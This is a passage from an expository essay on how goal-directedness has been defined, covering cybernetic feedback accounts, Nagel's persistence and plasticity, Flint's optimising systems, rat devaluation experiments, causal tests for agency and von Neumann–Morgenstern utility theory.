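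Taylor's complaint that the essay never defines "correlation" is more damaging. He took the word loosely, so that two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. Suppose a clock's spring runs down and its hands stop at twelve, just as the church bell strikes noon. The clock has reached a final condition and a definite correlation in time with another event, so it seems to have had a goal, although Rosenblueth and colleagues expressly denied that clocks have one. This counts against the definition even as a stipulation, because a reader who accepts it still can't tell what it applies to.

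Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo reaches a ship, but it also uses up its fuel and makes a loud noise, and observers call the ship its goal because they know what navies want. This too is a problem for the stipulation, since the essay was supposed to classify behaviour by observing it. The phrase "may be interpreted" also leaves the interpreter unspecified. Rosenblueth and colleagues had admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they thought the concept too useful to give up.

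Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they describe a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a human driver.

Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. Whether a person or a machine is steering would make very little difference to the man. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines and people need entirely separate theories of behaviour. It doesn't help identify the goal, though, because Rosenblueth and Wiener state at the start what the car is trying to do. A car meant only to frighten the man might behave the same way until the last moment.

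They had also complained that Taylor offered no account of his own, so he gave one in his rejoinder. He said behaviour is purposeful if whoever is behaving desires something and acts in a way they believe will bring it about. He allowed the belief to be unconscious, as when a man sits down without thinking and the chair collapses under him. He added that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed virtually the same thesis as theirs in 1917, using a thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as examples.

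Taylor's account is plausible for the everyday sense of "purpose". Rosenblueth and Wiener could have accepted it as a description of usage and kept their own definition for machines. But the 1943 essay based the concept of purpose on people's awareness of their own voluntary actions, and called the purpose of such an action a physiological fact. Taylor was entitled to dispute these claims about people. The essay's restriction of "teleological" to behaviour under negative feedback was openly stipulated, so a different account of desire is no objection to it.

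### The missing mouse

Rosenblueth and colleagues said that behaviour under negative feedback depends on signals from the goal. But a cat at an empty mousehole receives no signals from a mouse, and there is no distance between cat and mouse for it to reduce. Scheffler called this the problem of the missing goal-object. Lee and McShea recount in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) that he also raised it about people, since the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail could never have guided anyone who searched for them.

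A missing object is a different problem from simple failure. A thermostat with a broken boiler may never get the room to 20 degrees, but it can still measure 15 and register an error of 5, because the target is set on its dial. A theorist could treat the cat the same way by placing the target inside it, perhaps as an expectation of a mouse. The definition would then depend on the cat's internal state, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately left the internal organisation of the things they studied out of their method.

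A cat waiting at a mouse hole keeps returning to the patch of floor in front of it. If someone carries the cat across the room, it walks back. A theorist who considers only outcomes could stipulate that crouching there is the cat's goal, but anyone who relied on this would wrongly expect the cat to stay there when a mouse ran out.

A better repair is to ask what the cat would do. Perhaps it is after a mouse because it would catch one if one appeared. This leads to Scheffler's related problem, that several goals can fit the same behaviour. The cat would probably also pounce on a small bird, and it might drink a bowl of cream if offered one. Experiments can narrow the choice, for example by offering the cat a mouse and a bird at once, but they can't separate outcomes that always occur together, such as the cat catching a mouse and the house having one fewer mouse at large.

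A theorist who isn't concerned with ordinary usage can accept that the cat has many goals, but then she can no longer speak of "the goal" of its behaviour, or use it to predict what the cat will do when two of those goals conflict.

### Nagel and the ball in the bowl

Later theorists tried to make the definition stricter by considering how a system behaves across a range of conditions. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1979 both relied on two features, which Lee and McShea describe as follows:

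- **Persistence** is a system's tendency to return to its path towards the goal after something knocks it off course. A torpedo that turns towards a noisy pod of whales is persistent if it resumes its course to the ship once they have gone.
- **Plasticity** is its tendency to find a path to the goal from different starting points. The torpedo is plastic if it can reach the ship from the south or from the west.

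*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) retells one of Sommerhoff's examples, a rat in a flooded maze. His general idea was that a system's response must match its circumstances. For example, a room stays near 20 degrees if the window is open and there is more heating, or if the window is closed and there is less. The other two combinations leave the room too cold or too hot. Roughly, the outcome is a goal if the system reliably produces the matching response over some range of circumstances.

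A ball in a bowl has both plasticity and persistence, since it ends up at the bottom from anywhere on the side, even after a nudge. To exclude it, Nagel added the condition that the variables controlling the outcome must be independent. The value of one at a given moment must leave the others free to take any of their usual values, except where the system's own control mechanism connects them. For example, a boiler can be on or off when a room is at 19.5 degrees, and the two are connected only because somebody wired them that way. Similarly, healthy kidneys remove more water when the blood contains too much, but in kidney failure the blood can be too dilute while the kidneys do nothing about it.

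The ball has no such pair of variables. Near the bottom of a smooth round bowl of radius *r*, the force pulling a ball of mass *m* back towards the centre is approximately

*F* = −(*mg*/*r*)*x*,

where *x* is its distance from the centre and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 100-gram ball in a bowl of radius 20 centimetres, the force is about 0.1 newtons at 2 centimetres and about 0.2 at 4. Once the ball is 2 centimetres out, the force can't take some other value. The position fixes it, so nothing is left over to do the controlling.

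The condition is reasonable, but it depends on what one holds constant. If the wiring stays as it is, a room at 19.5 degrees fixes the state of the boiler just as firmly. If one may imagine the wiring cut, one may also imagine the bowl flattened. Nagel must first decide which features are variables and which are background, and the laws of physics alone don't settle that. An engineer still has good reason to draw the line where Nagel did. A thermostat can fail while the room and the boiler remain in order, so it makes sense to look for the faulty part, whereas the ball has no part to repair.

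The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected that Nagel's theory cannot account for impossible goals, because Nagel required a system to be capable of reaching its goal. Tugby calls the wider difficulty the "problem of failure".

### Flint's optimising systems

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that deliberately lets the ball in. He was defining an "optimising system" rather than a goal, but its set of target states does much the same work. A system qualifies if:

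1. there is a set of target configurations, such as all the arrangements in which the ball is at the bottom;
2. there is a larger set of configurations, the basin of attraction, from any of which the system tends to move into the target set; and
3. it continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way.

Strictly, the third condition adds little, because a system that is disturbed but stays inside the basin still has the same tendency. But it does highlight how large a disturbance the system can withstand, which Flint used to measure how robust different systems are.

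One of Flint's examples is a computer finding the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². Suppose each adjustment is 0.05 times the slope. Starting from 1, the guesses are 1, 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and they approach 1.414. If somebody overwrites the guess with 2 while the program is running, the next guess is 1.2 and the program recovers. Flint allowed the guess to be any number, which is too broad. If somebody overwrites it with −1, the program settles on −1.414, which also makes the expression zero but isn't the answer he wanted.

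Flint's definition excludes several other systems. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls come to rest somewhere different if a player moves one while they are rolling. The cap on a bottle keeps the water in, but it doesn't bring spilled water back, so the target set is the same size as the basin. A growing tree does qualify, since it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch. Flint didn't call the tree a goal-directed agent, and he thought it was a mistake to look for one part that does the optimising.

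The three approaches agree about most of the simple cases:

| Case | Rosenblueth and colleagues: teleological behaviour | Nagel: goal-directed system | Flint: optimising system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and boiler keeping a room at 20 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse going to cheese it can see | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball settling in a bowl | Probably not, since it supplies no energy of its own | No | Yes, weakly |
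| Cat at an empty mousehole, with a caught mouse as the outcome | No | No | No |

Flint treated optimisation as a matter of degree, which makes his answer on the ball less strange. A ball in a valley rolls back after a push unless a barrier stops it. If a robot lifts the ball over barriers, the ball and robot together can overcome many more disturbances. Flint also asked whether a tiny change to a system would give it a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, but no comparably small change will make a ball settle halfway up the side of a bowl. This captures much of the contrast Nagel wanted to draw, but in Flint's account a system can have a target even if no small change would alter it.

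This definition has the drawback of covering many dull things. Mathematicians call the states that a system settles into an attractor, and *Defining optimization* observes that most definitions of optimisation include any system that starts in an attractor's basin (the set of states that lead to it), although people usually care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. A hot metal bar, for instance, tends towards an even temperature from almost any initial distribution of heat. The definition also fits some ambitious aims poorly, because they have no target configuration. Flint noticed that someone trying to make money has no final bank balance to settle at and just keeps trying to increase it.

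The definition also doesn't allow for giving up a goal. A cat eventually leaves the mousehole, whereas the ball always returns to the bottom of the bowl. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors. They require an action to begin in relation to a goal, adapt to disturbances, and end properly, which can mean abandoning the goal coherently. This is closer to how people talk about cats, and it probably excludes the thermostat.

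### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and tried to measure the two features in organisms that most people already agree are goal-directed. They defined persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves an organism makes, *G* is the number that take it closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. Random movement scores 0 and constant progress scores 1.

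To measure plasticity, they plotted the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance, found the slope *S* of the best-fitting line, and defined plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*. An organism that always goes straight to its goal has a slope and a plasticity of 1, and one that wanders more has a steeper slope and a lower plasticity.

The first test used recordings of *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical increased steadily towards one end. In one stretch of the channel, 13,283 of 25,808 moves (51.5%) went towards the higher concentration, compared with 50% expected by chance, so persistence was only about 0.03. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the position of the finishing line.

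The second subject was a person who tried to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. When the finger was three to four squares away, 85 of 120 moves (71%) brought it closer, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Persistence was therefore 0.48. But the person wandered a lot over 40 runs, and plasticity was only about 0.18.

Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The first conclusion seems right for these organisms, since the person's persistence varied with distance from the heat. The evidence for the second is weaker. It relies on the bacteria scoring low on persistence and high on plasticity while the person scored the reverse, but Lee and McShea warned against comparing results from such different experiments. They also calculated the bacteria's plasticity only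 from those that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them, which favours short paths. Their thought experiment supports the second conclusion better, because someone who zigzags towards a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step, has high persistence and low plasticity.

McShea's wider theory places the source of direction outside the organism, in a "field" such as the chemical gradient. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) restates the theory and says that goal-directedness in this sense requires no intentionality. This kind of theory might explain the cat's behavior better, because the smell of mice around a hole could direct the cat when no mouse was there.

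The measurements can't identify an organism's goal, however, because the experimenter has to specify the goal before counting any moves. The bacteria's finishing lines were imaginary, and Lee and McShea placed the first of them arbitrarily. They also cautioned that the scores can't show whether something has a goal at all. A ball sinking slowly down the side of a bowl of thick oil never moves away from the bottom and never takes a detour, so it would score a perfect 1 on both measures.

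## Goals as consequences that control behaviour

Researchers who study how animals learn call an action goal-directed if the animal does it because it knows what the action brings about and wants that result now. A rat's pressing a lever for food can meet this definition, since the rat may stop once the food has made it ill. A ball's sinking through oil does not, even though the ball gets a perfect score for heading to the bottom of the bowl, because it would sink just the same if the bottom were scalding hot.

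The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine are the names most closely linked to this definition. Behaviourists had dropped words such as "goal" and "intention" as unscientific, as *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* recounts, so anyone who wanted to bring them back needed a way to test for goals in an animal that can't talk. *Actions and Habits* (2018) sets out two criteria that an action has to meet:

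- **The desire criterion:** the animal acts because it wants the outcome. If the outcome loses its value, the animal should do the action less.
- **The belief criterion:** the animal acts because it believes that the action causes the outcome. A loss of value should reduce the action because of that causal link, and not for some other reason.

An action that doesn't meet both criteria is a habit. A familiar cue sets it off, whether or not the animal still wants the result. Someone who means to drive to the shops on a Saturday but finds herself halfway to the office has acted from habit in this sense.

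Dickinson's own 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, is more theoretical. The animal must represent both the causal relationship and the outcome's current value, and these representations must interact "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". Other definitions leave out the representations. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines goal-directed actions as those that demonstrably change when their consequences, or the value of those consequences, change. An action can meet one of these definitions but not the other, because the first concerns the animal's internal processes and the second its behaviour in experiments.

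### Spoiling the food

The standard experiment comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whether they pressed or not.
2. One group of rats acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead.
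3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food of either kind arrived.

The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats, whether the two foods had been given on separate days or alternated within each session. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The control rats had also come to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Withholding food in the last stage is just as important, because if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned at the lever that it now led to something unpleasant. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Nothing had happened at the lever to weaken a habit, so a rat acting purely from habit should have pressed as much as before.

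The last stage also covers the cat at the empty mousehole. A rat pressing a lever that no longer delivers anything is in much the same position, and its pressing can still be goal-directed under the definition, because the outcome only has to be part of what the animal knows and wants. To find out whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird, an experimenter could make it dislike the taste of mice and see whether it still waits. The same test could help to separate outcomes that always occur together. If the cat stops waiting, it was probably waiting for a meal and not for the house to have one fewer mouse.

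Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found a complication. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. They injected eight rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, straight after the sugar session, and the other eight six hours later, when it no longer put them off the sugar. The groups had worked at similar rates in that session. The rats injected immediately had performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 times for the other group.

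The next day the rats had 30 minutes with the chain and lever but no sugar. Those that had fallen ill immediately did less of the second action than the others (F = 11.9, where about 4.6 is enough for statistical significance at the 5% level). The groups did not differ on the first action. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill after the sugar, and half of them could then taste it again. The ones that tasted it did less of the first action.

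Balleine and colleagues concluded that a rat learns it no longer likes the sugar only by tasting it again, a process they call incentive learning. They attributed the drop in the second action to a simpler, Pavlovian process in which signs that food is coming excite the animal directly. Robert Rescorla had earlier found that rats cut back without a second taste, but his rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so the action he measured was closer to the reward.

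So the devaluation test can produce both false positives and false negatives. An animal may do less of an action after devaluation even though it doesn't believe that the action causes anything, which satisfies the desire criterion but not the belief criterion. An animal whose action is goal-directed may also keep doing it because it hasn't discovered that its tastes have changed. These errors are possible only if "goal-directed" means more than passing the test, which is a good reason to prefer Dickinson's theoretical version.

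### Breaking the link and forming the habit

Other experiments change the causal link between action and food without changing the food itself. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual method, contingency degradation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter starts to deliver the same food whether or not it presses. The rat presses less, presumably because pressing no longer makes a difference, though it could simply be less hungry. In a harsher version, pressing the lever stops the food. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat whose pressing is goal-directed will then stop pressing, while a rat with a habit will continue.

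If a goal is a consequence that controls behaviour, a mouse that runs to its cheese every time has not yet shown that it has one. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that researchers moved away from mazes partly because an animal in a maze may simply be drawn towards signs of food, and would approach them whether or not approaching helped. A mouse that learned to back away from the cheese because doing so brought the cheese closer would be much better evidence of a goal.

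Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In 1982 Adams trained some rats with 100 food-rewarded lever presses and others with 500, then devalued the food so that the rats no longer wanted it. In a test without food, only the rats with less training pressed less as a result.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports a similar indifference in rats that had learned which of two levers to press in response to each of two signals. Rats that had been made averse to the pellets pressed as much as the others when no pellets came, but clearly less once pellets arrived again (F = 19.31). If the experimenters had tested the rats only with food, they might have mistaken these habits for goal-directed actions.

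But more practice does not always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded some rats after a fixed number of presses and others after a varying number. Control by the goal seemed to grow with training in both groups. Dickinson's explanation of habits may account for this. He suggests that an animal loses track of what its action does when it presses at a steady rate and rarely experiences not pressing and getting nothing. Where food depends on the number of presses, a rat that slows down soon earns less, so it keeps getting evidence that pressing matters.

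It is also harder to show that an action is habitual than that it is goal-directed, because the evidence for habit is usually the lack of a difference between two groups, and a small experiment can easily miss a modest difference. An action can also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. *Actions and Habits* describes two systems that run in parallel and add together, so a rat may press partly because it wants the pellet and partly because it always presses in that box.

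### What the definition leaves out

The most obvious omission from the two criteria is awareness, since a rat can meet both whether or not it is conscious of wanting anything. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that it is too simple to equate the split between goals and habits with the one between intentional and automatic behaviour. It instead classifies an action by what the action varies with, which does not depend on what the person notices about themselves. If Tom drinks beer after work to get drunk, he would accept another drink with the same effect, whereas if he drinks from habit, the time and place matter more.

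The criteria also apply to one action and one outcome at a time, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* specifies that the animal must want the outcome at the moment of choice. This works well for a lever press but is hard to apply to a long pursuit such as a career. If a woman has made the same monthly pension payment for thirty years and carries on after inheriting a fortune, the payment would count as a habit by this definition. Most people would still say that a comfortable retirement had been her goal all along.

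Researchers accept these losses because the narrower concept lets them do experiments. *Hierarchical Action Control* credits it with producing evidence of goal-directed action in several species and helping to find the brain systems responsible. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* applies it to depression, schizophrenia and ADHD, where a patient might fail to learn what an action does, to value the result, or to combine the two. Carnap would have called the concept fruitful, and it is hard to see how a definition that required awareness could have supported the same research on rats.

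Its defenders have been fairly modest about what the tests prove. Heyes and Dickinson, replying to the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, said they had stressed the practical value of their criteria rather than the criteria's logical force. They agreed that nobody can test a single belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food, one can always suppose it wants something else from pressing. An experimenter has to make such suppositions implausible one at a time, as Adams and Dickinson did with their control group.

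### Agents that would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar test for any system that one can describe with a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

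Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it intended with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

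and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.30 chance and choosing left gives it 0.70, so a mouse that understands the ice will set off to the left to reach cheese on the right.

To express this, Kenton and colleagues divide the variables into two kinds. **Object-level variables** represent what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. **Mechanism variables** represent the rules that connect these events, which here are *p*, *q* and the mouse's own rule for choosing. The difference is clearest if the mouse plays many times. If an experimenter moves the mouse by hand in one round, this changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adjust. Changing the ice for every round changes a mechanism variable, and the mouse can learn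 to choose differently.

Their procedure finds what the mouse is after as well as whether it is an agent:

1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. It responds to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese.
2. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer responds to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
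3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It no longer responds to the location of the cheese either, which confirms that it had been responding because of what its choice could bring about.

Getting the cheese is therefore the mouse's goal, or in their terms its utility. The third step serves much the same purpose as the belief criterion. The mouse has to be aware of a change before it can adapt to it, just as the rats in incentive learning had to taste the sugar again.

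The goal that the procedure identifies depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out the real utility, the procedure will label whatever leads directly to it as the utility. Without the cheese in the model, the mouse's goal would be to stand on a particular square.

### The rewired thermostat

Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) considers a case that Kenton and colleagues had also used, in which somebody connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Suppose the room from the earlier example starts at 20.5 degrees with the window open, and loses 1 degree every five minutes through the window and another 2 when the air conditioner runs. After five minutes the room is at 19.5, so the thermostat signals for heat, which turns on the air conditioner. The room is at 16.5 after ten minutes and 13.5 after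 fifteen. Without the thermostat, it would have been at 17.5 after fifteen minutes.

The error has grown from 0.5 to 6.5, but the thermostat still follows the same rule. It is not an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*, although the feedback definitions counted the thermostat and its boiler as a clear case of pursuing a goal. The thermostat has failed in the same way as the habitual rat, which keeps pressing a lever even though pressing it now stops its food.

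Levine adds that an agent which kept succeeding after such changes would need a model of what causes what, citing a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, if an agent knows how its surroundings have changed and chooses almost optimally after every change in a large family, an observer who knows what it is trying to achieve can work out its causal model from its choices. For example, the observer could vary how likely a patient is to have the condition that one of two treatments cures. The probability at which the agent switches treatments shows how effective it takes each one to be.

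The theorem does not strictly apply to the thermostat, because it assumes that the agent's decision leaves the relevant parts of the environment unchanged, and a thermostat's function is to change the temperature. The theorem also leaves open how the agent stores the model, and whether it does so in any recognisable form. Dickinson's definition requires a representation inside the animal, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without clearly meeting his definition.

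### Who draws the diagram

MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure of goal-directedness is based on prediction, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The modeller has to label the mechanism variables by hand. A modeller can diagram the same mouse with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when the diagram includes them.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what the modeller treats as its rule. Suppose a thermostat reverses its switch whenever the error has grown for ten minutes. After the rewiring, it soon turns the air conditioner off when the room is cold. A modeller who treats the direction of the switch as the thermostat's rule will say that the rule has changed and that the device is an agent. Another modeller may treat the whole program as one fixed rule that takes in recent temperatures and gives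 a switch position. That rule was the same before and after the rewiring, so on this view the device is not an agent. The modellers reach different conclusions even though they agree about every event in the room. A modeller could likewise deny that the mouse is an agent by treating its way of learning as a single rule that it follows all its life.

Repeated rounds make the labels less arbitrary, because an experimenter can say what stays fixed within a round and what the mouse can learn between rounds. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a round, and there is no obvious answer for a thermostat that runs all winter.

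MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is only yes or no. In the idealised procedure, any change in the mouse's rule is enough for a yes, so a mouse that barely adjusts gets the same verdict as one that adjusts perfectly. This fits badly with rats whose pressing is partly habit. But they concede that changing a system's surroundings may reveal something their own method misses. A goal that happens to fit a system's behaviour in familiar conditions may stop fitting when conditions change, whereas the system's real goal should still predict its behaviour.

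### Counting the designer

Kenton and colleagues do, however, count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built the device differently had they known it would control a cooler. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a trained AI system whose policy no longer changes generally isn't an agent by their definition, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

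This has some merit, but including the maker means that a great many things count as part of an agent. A rubber doorstop can't adapt to a heavier door, but its manufacturer would have made it bigger, so the doorstop and manufacturer together count as an agent. Even the rock in the pipe is part of an agent if a plumber chose it to fit. In each case the person does all the adapting, which is roughly what the engineer's neighbour said about the thermostat at the start.

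Including the creation process also makes it harder to distinguish goals from habits. A rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value, but it would never have formed the habit if pressing had produced nothing. The rat together with its training would have behaved differently if pressing had had different consequences, so it passes the test that the rat alone fails.

Where to draw the system's boundary depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose an electrician has connected a thermostat to the wrong machine. A householder predicting what it will do tonight should leave the designer out of the system, because the designer will not be there to fix it. A company deciding whether to order next year's model for buildings that need cooling should include the designer, who could adapt the model by then.

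## Goals as utility functions

The rat experiments test for one goal at a time, but most agents want several things and have to trade them off. A cat may want both a mouse and cream, and what it does will depend on how much it wants each and how likely it is to get it. Economists and game theorists usually describe such an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent's goal is then to maximize the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

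The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for this description in the 1940s. They began with preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, such as a mousehole from which a mouse emerges on two days in five. Levine states their theorem with four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
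- **Transitivity:** if it prefers cream to a mouse and a mouse to a bird, it prefers cream to a bird.
- **Continuity:** small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences. If it prefers cream to a mouse, it still does when there is a tiny enough chance that the cream won't come.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers. If it prefers cream to a mouse, it prefers a 30% chance of cream to a 30% chance of a mouse, so long as the other 70% is the same in both.

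If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function *u* such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(*ω*)*u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ *M*(*ω*)*u*(*ω*),

where *L*(*ω*) is the probability that *L* gives outcome *ω*. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Anyone may replace *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, just as one may replace Celsius with Fahrenheit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out proofs of both the existence and the uniqueness of *u* in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

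The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, which requires indifference between two lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if one has two draws and the other has one. Levine doesn't need this axiom because he defines a lottery as a probability distribution, which makes the two lotteries identical. Someone who prefers the two-draw lottery because she enjoys the suspense violates Reduction, but her preference can't be expressed under Levine's definition.

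### Getting numbers from choices

The textbook also explains how to work out the numbers from an agent's choices. For a cat, it might go like this:

1. Pick two outcomes to fix the scale. Let catching nothing have utility 0 and a mouse have utility 1.
2. For an outcome that ranks between them, find a lottery that the cat likes equally well. If a certain bird is as good to it as a 40% chance of a mouse, then *u*(bird) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.
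3. For an outcome that ranks above a mouse, put that outcome in the lottery. If a certain mouse is as good as a 50% chance of cream, then 1 = 0.5 × *u*(cream), so *u*(cream) = 2.

These utilities predict a choice the cat has not yet faced. A 30% chance of cream has an expected utility of 0.6, and a coin toss between a bird and a mouse has 0.7, so the cat should take the coin toss. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 changes the two values to 11 and 12, and the prediction stays the same. The theorem gives more than a ranking, because squaring the utilities keeps the four outcomes in order but changes the two values to 1.2 and 0.58, which reverses the prediction.

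If the cat takes the chance of cream after all, and not by mistake, its preferences break at least one axiom and no utility function of this kind represents them. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't require the cat to calculate anything, or to have anything in its head that corresponds to *u*.

The empty mousehole is no great problem for this definition. If the cat gives a mouse a 30% chance of appearing, waiting has an expected utility of 0.3, and the cat will wait unless another option has a higher one. Strictly, using the cat's own probabilities goes beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes known probabilities, but Frank Ramsey had already sketched in 1926 how to infer a person's beliefs and utilities together from their choices.

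### From pleasure to preference

For Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him, "utility" concerned pleasure or happiness. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto objected that choices can show that someone prefers tea to coffee, but not that she gets twice as much pleasure from it. According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on preferences and seemed to have eliminated utility permanently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reintroduced it almost immediately.

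The word "utility" came back into use with a different meaning. If utility is pleasure, "she chose tea because it had more utility for her" gives a possibly mistaken reason for her choice. But if utility is a number that represents her preferences, the sentence adds very little to "she chose tea because she preferred it".

Daniel Ellsberg's *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) distinguishes the two notions. Earlier economists wanted to measure satisfaction, which a person can get from a guaranteed outcome without any gamble. The newer utility numbers are derived from choices between gambles. The two scales are easy to confuse because both have an arbitrary unit and zero, but they need not agree.

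*VNM expected utility theory* explains that if someone won't risk $100 for a 10% chance of $1,000, then *u*($100) is greater than 0.1 × *u*($1,000) + 0.9 × *u*($0). One person might refuse the bet because the first hundred dollars would please her far more than any later hundred. Another might get the same pleasure from every dollar but hate gambling. Money satisfies them differently, but if they make the same choices about every gamble, they have the same utility function in the VNM sense.

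The economist John Harsanyi tried to get a moral conclusion out of the new notion. His Aggregation Theorem, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, ranks lotteries by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall. It assumes that:

1. the overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory;
2. so does each person's ranking; and
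3. if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking orders outcomes by the sum of everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, given suitable scales. Harsanyi took this to prove the utilitarian doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being.

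Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). John Weymark developed the objection. Suppose well-being has an independent measure, *w*, and Ann and Bob are both cautious, so each has the utility function *u* = √*w*. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Bob 0, and another gives each of them 36. Total well-being is 100 under the first policy and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first. Total utility is 10 under the first and 12 under the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the second. His formula would then give extra weight to people who are badly off, which is a rival view to utilitarianism.

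According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, the objection rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is only ordinal. The claim is true in one sense, though the cat example seems to contradict it. The cat's coin toss had an expected utility of 0.7, and its chance of cream had 0.6. Squaring these averages, rather than the utilities of the individual outcomes, gives 0.49 and 0.36, which still rank the coin toss higher. Averages are the convenient way to represent the cat's preferences, but those preferences don't prove that 0.7 measures how well off the cat is.

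Greaves, defending Harsanyi, thinks the dispute is about semantics. She argues that the objection wrongly assumes that words such as "well-being" already referred to one particular numerical scale, out of several, before decision theory. If they didn't, there was no fact that Ann's 100 was really 100 and not 10, and Harsanyi could choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it.

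If she is right, Harsanyi didn't change the subject, because the old subject wasn't definite enough to change. But her defence still assumes that the scale derived from gambles is among those that "well-being" could have meant. Somebody who thinks people can compare amounts of happiness without thinking about gambles has a reason to reject that premise, and stipulating a meaning for "utility" doesn't establish it.

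### Choosing and preferring

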